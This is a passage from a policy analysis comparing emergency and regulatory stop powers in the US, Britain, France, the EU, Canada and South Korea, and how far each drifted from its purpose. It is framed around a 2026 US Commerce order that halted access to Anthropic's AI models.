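The target and the legal instrument changed the most. Is-informed letters had usually concerned sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers, often in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June 2026 letter cut off hospitals and researchers in allied countries from the two AI models. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

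The low score for duration may be misleading. Lutnick set no end date, and the models came back because Anthropic reached an agreement with him. A company that refused to negotiate might have had its models shut off for much longer.

The order's purpose is harder to judge because officials gave several reasons for it. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which no fix by Anthropic could have achieved. Some observers suspected retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. But officials say they first asked for a fix, and they lifted the order fairly quickly. They also asked OpenAI to limit its launch, which makes a campaign against Anthropic alone less likely. Most plausibly, officials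 had a real security concern, and bad relations with Anthropic made them quicker to impose an order.

The order stopped people from using finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and an export licence requirement does not obviously apply to a training run inside an American data centre. It could still disrupt training by restricting foreign researchers' access to the model. AI companies employ many such researchers, and some work directly with a model's weights, the part that most clearly counts as technology under the regulations. If Commerce required a licence for that access while a model was still in training, the company might have to take part of its team off the project.

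## Emergency laws in Britain, France, the European Union, Canada and South Korea

An American president can keep an emergency going unless two thirds of both houses override him. In Britain, France and Canada, by contrast, emergency measures lapse unless parliament approves them, and in South Korea a simple majority of parliament can end martial law. The European Union, however, has used a treaty article on shortages to avoid votes it would otherwise need.

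### Britain's order against an Icelandic bank

On 8 October 2008 the British Treasury used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank. Landsbanki had sold online savings accounts in Britain under the name Icesave, and the government feared that British savers would lose their money. JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008) put the frozen assets at nearly $4 billion. *Iceland bank freeze 'used anti-terror laws'* estimated them at £4 billion, then nearly $7 billion.

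The *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* lets the Treasury freeze assets without any link to terrorism. The Treasury needs only a reasonable belief that a foreign government or a resident of a foreign country has taken, or is likely to take, action that harms the British economy or threatens the life or property of British nationals or residents. *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* relied only on the economic ground. The Treasury made the order at 10:00, it took effect at 10:10, and Parliament received it at noon.

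According to the explanatory notes to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, the economic trigger came from a 1964 law that itself re-enacted emergency powers, and the 2001 Act added threats to life and property as triggers. The freeze therefore fell within the Act's wording, although it would have surprised anyone who knew only the title. The government had put an old economic power into a bill introduced two months after the September 11 attacks, which became law in 32 days.

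In its *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* (2003), the Privy Counsellor Review Committee, a group of senior politicians, recommended moving freezing orders for emergencies other than terrorism into a more suitable law and letting the existing power lapse. It suggested using the bill that became the Civil Contingencies Act, whose emergency powers no government has used. The committee could also make any part of the 2001 Act expire after six months unless each house debated its report, and it applied this condition to the whole Act. But Parliament only had to hold the debates to keep the freezing power unchanged. The legal charity JUSTICE complained in a briefing on a later bill, *Terrorist Asset Freezing etc Bill House of Commons Committee Stage*, that ministers had still not dealt with the recommendation.

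The Act's time limits have worked better. A freezing order ends after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after two years in any case. Both houses approved the Landsbanki order on its twentieth day, according to WordDisk's *Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and the Treasury revoked it in June 2009. The two-year limit mattered more for a 2016 order against two Russians whom a public inquiry had found responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London. To continue the freeze, the Treasury had to make a new order, *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018* (2018), and ask Parliament for approval again.

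In 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down other asset freezes that ministers had imposed without a vote in Parliament. According to Counsel's *Prisoners of the state*, the judges contrasted them with the 2001 Act, which requires the Treasury to keep each order under review and both houses to approve it.

### France's state of emergency and the climate summit

France passed its state-of-emergency law in April 1955 to deal with the uprising in Algeria, which it then governed. The law covers "imminent danger" from serious breaches of public order, as well as public disasters. It lets officials ban gatherings, search homes and confine people to a particular place without first asking a judge. The government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which only Parliament can extend it.

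President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while attackers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. Within a week Parliament extended it for three months, by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly and with no votes against in the Senate. The extension law also made house arrest easier to impose. Officials had previously needed to show that a person's activity was dangerous, but now they needed only serious reasons to think that the person's behaviour posed a threat.

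Two weeks later Paris hosted the COP21 climate summit, and the interior minister put about two dozen activists under house arrest, though nobody accused them of terrorism. They had to stay home at night and report to the police three times a day. The government argued that the police were busy guarding against another attack and could not also handle riots at the summit. France's highest administrative court accepted this in December 2015, ruling that the danger a person posed did not have to be related to the danger that had led to the emergency.

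Two of the activists, the brothers Cédric and Joël Domenjoud, took their cases to Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Domenjoud v. France* (2024), found no direct link between their house arrest and fighting terrorism. It still ruled against Cédric, because officials had specific evidence about his conduct and past, the measure was fairly short, and the circumstances were very unusual. Joël won because officials had no comparable evidence about him. The court also held that France could not rely in his case on its formal suspension of some human rights duties during the emergency, since the situation did not strictly require his house arrest.

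The judges therefore allowed the government to use a terrorism emergency against a protester, provided it had good evidence against him. The government's argument that police were stretched was reasonable in the weeks after the attacks. But police are short of officers at most large events, so the same argument could justify emergency powers at many of them.

The French parliament extended the emergency six times. The reasons given included the 2016 European football championship, the Tour de France and the 2017 elections. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande said he would let the emergency end later that month, but that evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months.

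The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after almost two years. Two days earlier, milder versions of the main emergency powers had become ordinary law, including limits on a person's movements, home searches and the closure of places of worship. Officials may use these powers only to prevent terrorism, and they need a judge's approval for searches. That should protect climate activists from a repeat of 2015. The main provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

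### Article 122 and the votes it avoids

The first paragraph of Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, permits measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products, notably energy. It does not mention war or defence.

Article 122 is attractive because the European Parliament does not vote and no single country has a veto. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a measure, and the Council, where national governments sit, can adopt it with the votes of 15 of the 27 countries if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Verfassungsblog (2025) traces the habit of using Article 122 without Parliament to the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed.

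| Measure | Usual procedure | What Article 122 avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on energy companies' extra profits, 2022 | Taxes need every government's agreement | National vetoes |
| Defence loans, May 2025 | Industrial policy needs Parliament's approval | A vote in Parliament |
| Freeze on Russian central bank assets, December 2025 | Sanctions need every government's agreement at each renewal | National vetoes |

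The energy levy was a new kind of measure, but it was close to the article's original purpose because it responded to a real supply problem in energy, the sector the article names. Russia had cut gas supplies and prices had soared, so the EU told governments to collect at least 33% of oil, gas and coal companies' unusually high profits.

Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers governments €150 billion in loans to buy military equipment, was further from that purpose. In Agence Europe's *MEPs deplore European Commission's decision to use Article 122 of TFEU*, the Croatian member Karlo Ressler complained that Parliament was losing control over both the budget and the law. Parliament's negotiators met the Council twice about the budget, but Parliament could not vote the scheme down. In June 2025 its legal affairs committee recommended suing the Council, by 20 votes to none with three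 abstentions, according to Eunews (2025). Parliament decided to sue on 20 August.

Parliament also asked the EU's Court of Justice to keep the loans in force until the Court ruled, because it objected to the legal basis (European Parliament, *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*). The Court had not ruled by May 2026. By then the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, wanted the scheme to stay in force until a new law replaced it if the Council lost, Eunews (2026) reported. By late October the EU had completed the first round of loans, ending with €5.4 billion for Hungary (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan* (2026)). Even if Parliament wins, the ruling is unlikely to stop much of the lending.

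Parliament may well lose. In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court to uphold the scheme, although its aims resemble ordinary industrial policy, and worries that emergency procedures are becoming normal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the EU a strong reason to rearm quickly. But that need will last for years, and Parliament could have passed a permanent law while a short emergency scheme covered the first few months.

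The asset freeze departed furthest from the usual procedure. The EU had blocked about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets since 2022 through sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so any one government could have released the money by refusing to renew them. On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) under Article 122 to keep the assets blocked without these renewals. Hungary and Slovakia objected.

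The EU regulation freezing the Russian central bank's assets describes its measures as "exceptional and temporary", according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). But the freeze is to last as long as giving Russia the money would threaten "serious economic difficulties" in the EU, as quoted in The Insider's *Russia's central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*. That could be many years. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) calls the freeze permanent in practice and argues that it is foreign policy, which the EU treaties require member states to decide unanimously.

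The Council can reasonably reply that the war has already raised energy and food prices in Europe, and that giving Russia €210 billion to continue it would probably make matters worse. It would also have been dangerous to leave so much money dependent on one government's vote. Yet almost any important foreign policy decision affects the economy, so this reasoning would let the Council avoid the unanimity rule whenever it was inconvenient.

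Russia's central bank asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation on 27 February 2026. By October, judges had allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to join the case, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026).

### Canada's narrower law and its first use

Canada's War Measures Act of 1914 gave the cabinet almost unlimited power during a "real or apprehended" war, invasion or insurrection, and the cabinet decided by proclamation whether one existed. The government used it to intern Ukrainian Canadians in the First World War and Japanese Canadians in the Second. In October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister, police used it to arrest nearly 500 people, most of whom they never charged.

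In 1988 Canada's Parliament replaced the War Measures Act with the Emergencies Act, which has much stricter conditions. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Act defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety, is more than a province can handle, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other Canadian law. American supporters of authority-matching want courts to presume this last condition, which the Canadian Act states explicitly.

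For a public order emergency, the cabinet also needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat to Canada's security, as defined in the law on its intelligence service. The government must ask both houses to confirm the emergency within seven sitting days, and either house can end it. The emergency expires after 30 days unless the government extends it with Parliament's approval. Afterwards the government must hold an inquiry, which must report within 360 days.

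Prime Minister Justin Trudeau became the first to use Canada's Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. Truckers and other protesters, many of them angry about COVID-19 rules, had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks, as well as border crossings. The government banned certain gatherings and ordered banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a judge's authorisation, as the Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling* notes. Banks froze about 280 of them.

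The House of Commons approved the emergency by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. Trudeau ended it two days later, after police had cleared Ottawa and while the Senate was still debating it.

In February 2023 Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the Act's high threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed, ruling that there had been no national emergency and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. Police had cleared the busiest blocked border crossing, at Windsor, the day before Trudeau acted, which weakened the claim that ordinary laws were not enough.

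The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the ruling in January 2026. It found that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security" (Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*). The government won on some constitutional rights questions, according to its lawyers at McCarthy Tétrault (2026). Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* notes that the decision was unusual, because courts in countries with English legal traditions have usually deferred to governments over whether an emergency exists. The Act's wording helped the judges, who stressed that Parliament had used "narrowly defined terms" because of abuses under the old law (JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026)).

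The government argues that the judges relied on hindsight instead of asking whether ministers had acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. This is a fair concern, since ministers who expect judges to criticise their decision years later may act too late. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*. It will also hear appeals by two civil liberties groups on points they lost.

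### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable national emergency if keeping public order requires troops. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it.

At about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, though there was no war or uprising. He complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had cut his budget and impeached his officials, and he accused it of sympathy for North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

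The decree did not give Yoon any legal power to stop the Assembly from voting, so he tried to stop it by force. Police blocked the gates, and soldiers broke windows to enter the building. Members climbed over the fence while their staff barricaded the doors with furniture. At about 1 am, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 am that he would comply.

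The same check had failed in May 1980, when soldiers kept National Assembly members out of the building before they could vote to end an earlier period of martial law. In 2024 enough members arrived in time to vote, and many soldiers seemed unwilling to use force against them. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. The Assembly has since changed the law to bar soldiers and police from its building during martial law unless the speaker lets them in.

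### How many votes and how much time

| Measure | What happens without a vote | Votes needed to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Landsbanki freeze | Ends after 28 days | A majority in either house could refuse approval | About eight months |
| France, state of emergency | Ends after 12 days, then at each new end date | A majority in Parliament could refuse an extension | Almost two years |
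| EU, Russian asset freeze | Continues | 15 of 27 governments with 65% of the population, after a Commission proposal | Still in force in late 2026 |
| Canada, convoy emergency | Ends after seven sitting days without a government motion, or after 30 days | A majority in either house | Nine days |
| South Korea, martial law | Continues | 151 of 300 members | Six hours |

The French emergency lasted far longer than South Korea's martial law, even though the French rules required repeated votes to continue it and the Korean rules required none. French legislators feared another attack and kept voting for extensions, whereas President Yoon's opponents held a majority in the Korean Assembly. If his party had controlled the Assembly, martial law might have continued without a vote. Requiring fresh approval is therefore a weak check on a government with a loyal or frightened majority, though it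 does make legislators vote openly to keep an emergency in force.

Before December 2025, a single EU government could end the asset freeze by refusing to renew it. Since then, ending it has required a proposal from the Commission and the support of at least 15 governments.

Courts were much slower than parliaments. The first court ruling on Canada's nine-day emergency came 23 months after it ended. In France, Joël Domenjoud waited eight and a half years to win a case about a house arrest that had lasted less than three weeks.

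## Emergency and stop powers that stayed narrow, went unused or lapsed

Most emergency powers have not been used in the controversial ways that made IEEPA, Section 232 and the border wall law well known. Some have gone unused for decades, others ended on the date Congress set, and several regulators have used their stop powers for decades for little besides halting dangerous activities.

### Counting the powers nobody has used

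The Brennan Center spent two years listing the powers that a national emergency makes available and searching for uses of each one, Goitein told the Senate in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* (2024). By September 2019 it had found 136 powers, of which about 91 (67%) had apparently never been invoked. Presidents had used only six of them more than ten times. The Brennan Center says its list has since grown to 150 powers, but it gives no newer figure for the unused share.

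Studying only the famous abuses therefore makes drift look much more common than it is. It also makes the causes harder to find, because a feature of the abused laws may be just as common in laws that nobody has abused. In 2019, for example, 96 of the 136 powers required only the president's signature on a declaration. At most 45 of the 136 had ever been used, so at least 51 of those 96 had never been used. Easy activation may help a power to drift, but it isn't enough to cause drift by itself.

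The 67% figure needs some care because some of the unused powers are trivial, such as one that lets members of the Coast Guard act as notaries, and at least four are obsolete. The count also gives the notary law the same weight as IEEPA, which was the basis for 69 of the 78 emergencies declared by May 2024, according to Healy's (2024) testimony, also titled *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*. It leaves out powers that need no declared emergency, including Section 232 and export controls.

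A president can also suddenly start using a long-unused power. Healy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that few people reading the list in 2018 would have worried about the military construction law behind the border wall or the student loan law behind President Biden's debt cancellation. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds "surprisingly little abuse" of the powers before 2019, leaving IEEPA aside. Both writers attribute the earlier record to presidents' restraint, which a later president may not share.

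### Section 122 and its 150 days

Congress wrote Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 after President Nixon's import surcharge. It lets the president impose a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and only Congress can extend the surcharge. *Where Tariff Policy Stands Now*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, notes that no president used this power for half a century. President Trump invoked it on 20 February 2026, within hours of the Supreme Court striking down his tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A 10% surcharge took effect four days later.

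Trump announced the next day that he would raise the rate to 15% but never signed the order. He also applied one rate to every country, which Section 122 generally requires, although it lets a president concentrate on countries with large surpluses, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). A flat surcharge capped at 15% could not match the 145% tariff he had charged on Chinese goods under IEEPA, or single out Brazil.

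The trade court ruled 2–1 against the surcharge on 7 May. The majority held that "balance-of-payments deficits" meant what Congress understood by it in 1974, when the government used three specific measures of payments between the United States and other countries. Trump's proclamation relied on other figures, chiefly the trade deficit and the current account, which also counts investment income. The government had itself argued in the IEEPA case that Section 122 did not obviously apply to trade deficits, according to Opportimes' *CIT Panel Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*.

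According to Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026), the ruling helped only two importers and the state of Washington. The appeals court then suspended the judgment and remarked that the majority's opinion "may be incorrect". The appeal was still pending in mid-October, and importers may yet get refunds. The time limit ended the surcharge on 24 July, without a vote in Congress or a final ruling.

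New tariffs began at the same minute. During the 150 days, the US Trade Representative had investigated 60 economies under Section 301, the part of the 1974 act that covers unfair foreign trade practices. Section 301 requires an investigation before any action but sets no ceiling on the tariff rate. The Representative found that all 60 had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour, and most of their exports now face a tariff of 10% or 12.5%.

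| | IEEPA tariffs | Section 122 | Section 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate | None claimed | 15% | No fixed ceiling |
| Limit on duration | Annual renewal by the president | 150 days unless Congress extends it | Four years, unless an industry that benefits asks for more |
| Required first | A declared emergency | A proclamation | An investigation and public consultation |

Estimates differ on how fully the new tariffs replaced the surcharge. Bloomberg Economics calculated that the average US tariff rose by 0.1 percentage points to 10.7%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers*. Fitch, a credit rating agency, found that it fell from 9.4% to 7.4%, according to Lanka Business Online's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026). About half of that fall came from using newer trade data. With 2024 imports,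 the average would have been 8.4%, so the change of policy alone lowered it by about a tenth. In *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* (2026), the Tax Policy Center expects the new duties to raise about half as much money as the original IEEPA tariffs.

The time limit forced the administration to use a slower procedure. Officials published their proposal in June, accepted comments until 6 July and held a hearing the next day, according to Thompson Coburn's *Emerging Tariff Framework Post-Section 122* (2026). They then lowered the rate for five economies, capped the total duty for five more and exempted another 471 products, according to National Law Review's *Administration Imposes Broad Forced-Labor Section 301 Tariffs as Section 122 Surcharge Expires*. Importers had no such chance to comment under IEEPA. Still, the administration investigated 60 economies in about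 four months and found against all of them, so the investigation doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle.

A shorter limit had a similar result in Washington, DC. In August 2025 Trump took control of the city's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he threatened to keep control by declaring a national emergency, although Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers a president can activate with such a declaration covers the city's police. He let his control lapse in September, but National Guard troops stayed in the city under other authority.

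### How Section 215 expired

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask a secret court to order the handover of "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The power was broad for most of the time it was in force. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, on the theory that the whole collection was relevant because some of it might be. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

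Section 215 had an expiry date, which Congress had postponed several times with few changes to the law. After the leak, supporters needed votes from members who wanted reform, and in June 2015 Congress renewed the power only with a ban on bulk collection. The agency could still obtain call records through narrower requests, but it stopped doing so in 2019, after technical problems had led it to collect records it had no right to see.

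The power expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, and the Senate passed a version with stronger privacy protections in May, by 80 votes to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled their vote. Most members of both houses had voted to keep the power in some form, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. Under the National Emergencies Act, the same deadlock would have kept an emergency in force.

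After the lapse, the FBI could still use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before the deadline, and an older law still covered some business records, such as those of hotels and car rental firms. Investigators also had subpoenas and other tools, which probably made it easier for Congress to let the power expire.

### The end of the Covid emergency

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. The declaration let the government relax rules for hospitals and health insurance programmes, among other things. In the first months, underuse of emergency powers may have been a greater problem than overuse. Goitein argues that Trump could have used lawful powers to address the shortages of tests and ventilators, but that he was torn between wanting sweeping authority and wanting to avoid responsibility for the results.

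By 2022 the Biden administration was relying on the same emergency to cancel student debt. The Senate voted 48 to 47 to end the emergency that March, and 62 to 36 in November. Biden threatened to veto both resolutions, and the Democratic leaders of the House did not bring either to a vote.

Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and on 1 February the House voted 229 to 197 for Representative Paul Gosar's resolution to end the emergency. The White House, which had already promised to end the emergency on 11 May, opposed the resolution and warned that a sudden end would cause confusion in hospitals. The Senate passed the resolution 68 to 23 in late March, and Biden signed it on 10 April. Congress had never before ended an emergency by joint resolution under the National Emergencies Act.

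The emergency lasted just over three years, including more than a year after the Senate first voted to end it. Congress succeeded once control of the House had changed and the president had little left to lose by letting the emergency end.

### The power over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations in a national emergency. If he proclaims a "state or threat of war", he can do the same to "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress added the wire provision in January 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind, but the wording arguably covers the cables and equipment that carry the internet. Healy notes that people have called it a potential internet "kill switch".

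President Roosevelt used the radio power after Pearl Harbor. No president has used Section 706 to shut down the internet, and the limits in the statute do little to explain why. It does not define a threat of war, and the president can decide that one exists without anyone else's agreement. Congress can in theory end the president's control by concurrent resolution, but that is a legislative veto of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in *Chadha*.

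A better explanation is the damage that using the power would do. A president who shut down American networks would cut off banks, hospitals, much of the government and his own supporters on the first day. The government would also have to compensate the owners. A tariff spreads its costs over millions of purchases, and sanctions mostly hurt foreigners, so neither gives a president such an immediate reason to hold back. The deterrent is weaker for an order against one network or one company, which Section 706 also allows, because it would do the president far less harm.

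In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a more limited power for cyber emergencies, partly because Section 706, the broader power from 1942, was crude. Critics attacked their bill as an internet kill switch. It never became law, and Section 706 is still in force.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

No government has used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets British ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Part 2 replaced a 1920 law that governments had used twelve times, always over strikes.

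It lets ministers make regulations only in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be urgent, and ministers must have reason to think that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. They cannot ban strikes, introduce military conscription or amend the Human Rights Act.

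Ministers did not use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 during the COVID-19 pandemic, though it was the obvious occasion to do so. They imposed the first lockdown in England under a public health law from 1984 and took further powers in the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The government argued that Part 2 was for emergencies that left no time to legislate. This was a reasonable reading, since ministers could hardly claim that ordinary law was too slow when Parliament was sitting and willing to act.

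But the 1984 law was also easier for ministers to use. Its urgent procedure let them impose a lockdown first and gave Parliament 28 days to approve it, not counting long breaks. The regulations took effect on 26 March, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. Under Part 2, they would have lapsed within seven days without a vote. The strict conditions kept Part 2 from outgrowing its purpose, but partly because they led ministers to use a law with weaker conditions instead.

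### Reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island

Regulators' stop orders are closer to an AI halt than tariffs or sanctions are, because they require a company to stop running something that may be dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately if public health or safety requires it. The owner can then demand a hearing, and can ask the agency to suspend the order in the meantime if the evidence for it is inadequate.

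On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Over the next two months the commission ordered the owners of seven other reactors made by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to shut them down or keep them shut until they had made specified changes to equipment and training. Those reactors were running again within months. The commission required safety improvements at all reactors of other designs but did not shut them down.

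The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been closed for refuelling, and in July 1979 the commission ordered it to stay closed until after public hearings. The hearings grew to cover the managers' competence and cheating by operators in their exams, and the reactor did not restart until October 1985. The new issues all concerned whether the company could run a reactor safely, so the order kept its original purpose, but it had no end date and lasted more than six years.

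Much of this restraint comes from how the commission is designed. It can act only against those it licenses, its job is nuclear safety, and it has engineers who can say what must change before a reactor restarts. It also has little to gain from a shutdown, because it cannot ask for a share of the electricity sales or trade a restart for a foreign concession.

The greater danger with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be that it acts too late. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks, but then let the owner keep it running until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that wanting to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the decision to delay.

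### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators were slow too. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the European Union did so a day later, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis for grounding it. On 13 March, after new satellite data showed similarities between the two flights, the FAA issued an emergency order grounding the aircraft, which President Trump announced.

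The order covered only the MAX 8 and MAX 9, so older 737s kept flying. It lasted until 18 November 2020, when the agency approved new flight-control software and required extra pilot training. Twenty months is a long time for an emergency order, and the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion. But the cause of the crashes was still being fixed during that time, and the agency did not use the order to obtain anything unrelated to safety.

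The number of people affected helped to keep the order narrow. Airlines lost flights, passengers lost seats and Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters, so officials had strong reasons to end the grounding once the aircraft was safe. Regulators in other countries were checking the same evidence, which made it hard to prolong the grounding on a pretext. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, the agency grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It approved inspection instructions 18 days later, and planes began flying again within days.

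### Ten-day trading suspensions and *SEC v. Sloan*

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without first holding a hearing if it thinks investors need protection. Congress provided a separate procedure, with notice and a hearing, for longer suspensions.

The SEC avoided that procedure by issuing a new order for the same reasons each time the ten days ran out. It suspected Canadian Javelin, a mining company, of issuing misleading press releases, and kept the company's shares off the market from November 1973 to January 1975. Samuel Sloan, a trader who owned 13 of the shares, sued and argued the case himself.

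In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Sloan. The SEC said that ten days was often too short to investigate a fraud and inform investors, which was probably true. But Congress had set a ten-day limit, and the justices held that the SEC could not extend it by reissuing an order based on the same circumstances. The SEC also argued that Congress had known about the practice for years and left it alone, but the justices would not treat a few remarks in committee reports as approval.

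By the time the case reached the Court, the suspensions had ended. The justices decided it anyway, because any single order would expire after ten days, long before a court could review it, and the SEC might well do the same again.

By the same reasoning, a president probably could not proclaim a second 150-day surcharge under Section 122 over the same deficit, although that section does not expressly forbid it. The reasoning does not prevent a president from renewing a national emergency each year, because the National Emergencies Act allows it.

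The SEC later kept to a similar limit under much greater pressure. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, it used a different emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in about 800 financial stocks. By law the ban could last no more than 30 days, including extensions. The SEC let it expire on 8 October, after less than three weeks, while share prices were still collapsing. That December, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the costs of the ban appeared to outweigh its benefits.

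## What separates the powers that drifted from those that did not

The table compares 19 powers, from the Trading with the Enemy Act to ten-day trading suspensions. A "loose" trigger leaves almost everything to an official's judgement, while a "tight" one sets several conditions that a court could check. "Two thirds" means that ending a measure over the president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. The drift ratings are judgements that weigh trigger, target, instrument, duration and purpose together, and some are open to dispute.

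| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Do orders expire by themselves? | Votes to end one | Instrument named? | Money or bargaining gain? | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWEA, section 5(b), 1933–77 | President | Loose | No | Two thirds | Loosely | Money | Large |
| IEEPA sanctions | President | Loose | Yearly, unless he renews | Two thirds | Yes | Bargaining | Moderate |
| IEEPA tariffs | President | Loose | Yearly, unless he renews | Two thirds | No | Both | Large |
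| Section 232 | Commerce, president | Loose | No | Two thirds | Loosely | Both | Moderate |
| Border wall (section 2808) | President, defence secretary | Medium | Yearly, unless he renews | Two thirds | Yes | Money | Large |
| Chip export controls | Commerce | Loose | No | Two thirds | Yes | Both | Large |
| June 2026 AI order | Commerce | Medium | No | Two thirds | In part | Bargaining | Large |
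| British freezing orders | Treasury | Loose | 28 days without approval | Majority in either house | Yes | Some bargaining | Small |
| French state of emergency | Government | Medium | 12 days without approval | Majority | Yes | No | Moderate |
| EU Article 122 | Commission, Council | Loose | Not the asset freeze | 15 of 27 governments | No | Both | Large |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Cabinet | Tight | 30 days without approval | Majority in either house | Yes | No | Small, disputed |
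| South Korean martial law | President | Medium | No | 151 of 300 | Yes | No | Large, for six hours |
| Section 122 | President | Medium | 150 days | None needed | Yes | Money | Small, disputed |
| PATRIOT Act, section 215 | FBI, secret court | Loose | The law itself did | None needed | Loosely | No | Large until 2015 |
| Section 706 (networks) | President | Loose | No | Two thirds | Yes | No | None |
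| Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Tight | 7 days without approval | Majority in either house | No | No | None (unused) |
| Reactor shutdowns | Nuclear regulator | Medium | No | Two thirds | Yes | No | Small |
| Aircraft groundings | Aviation regulator | Medium | No | Two thirds | Yes | No | None |
| Trading suspensions | SEC | Loose | Ten days | None needed | Yes | No | Moderate until 1978 |

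Who decides explains very little about which powers drifted, because the executive or one of its agencies makes the first decision in almost every row of the table. Section 215 drifted even though it also required a court's approval.

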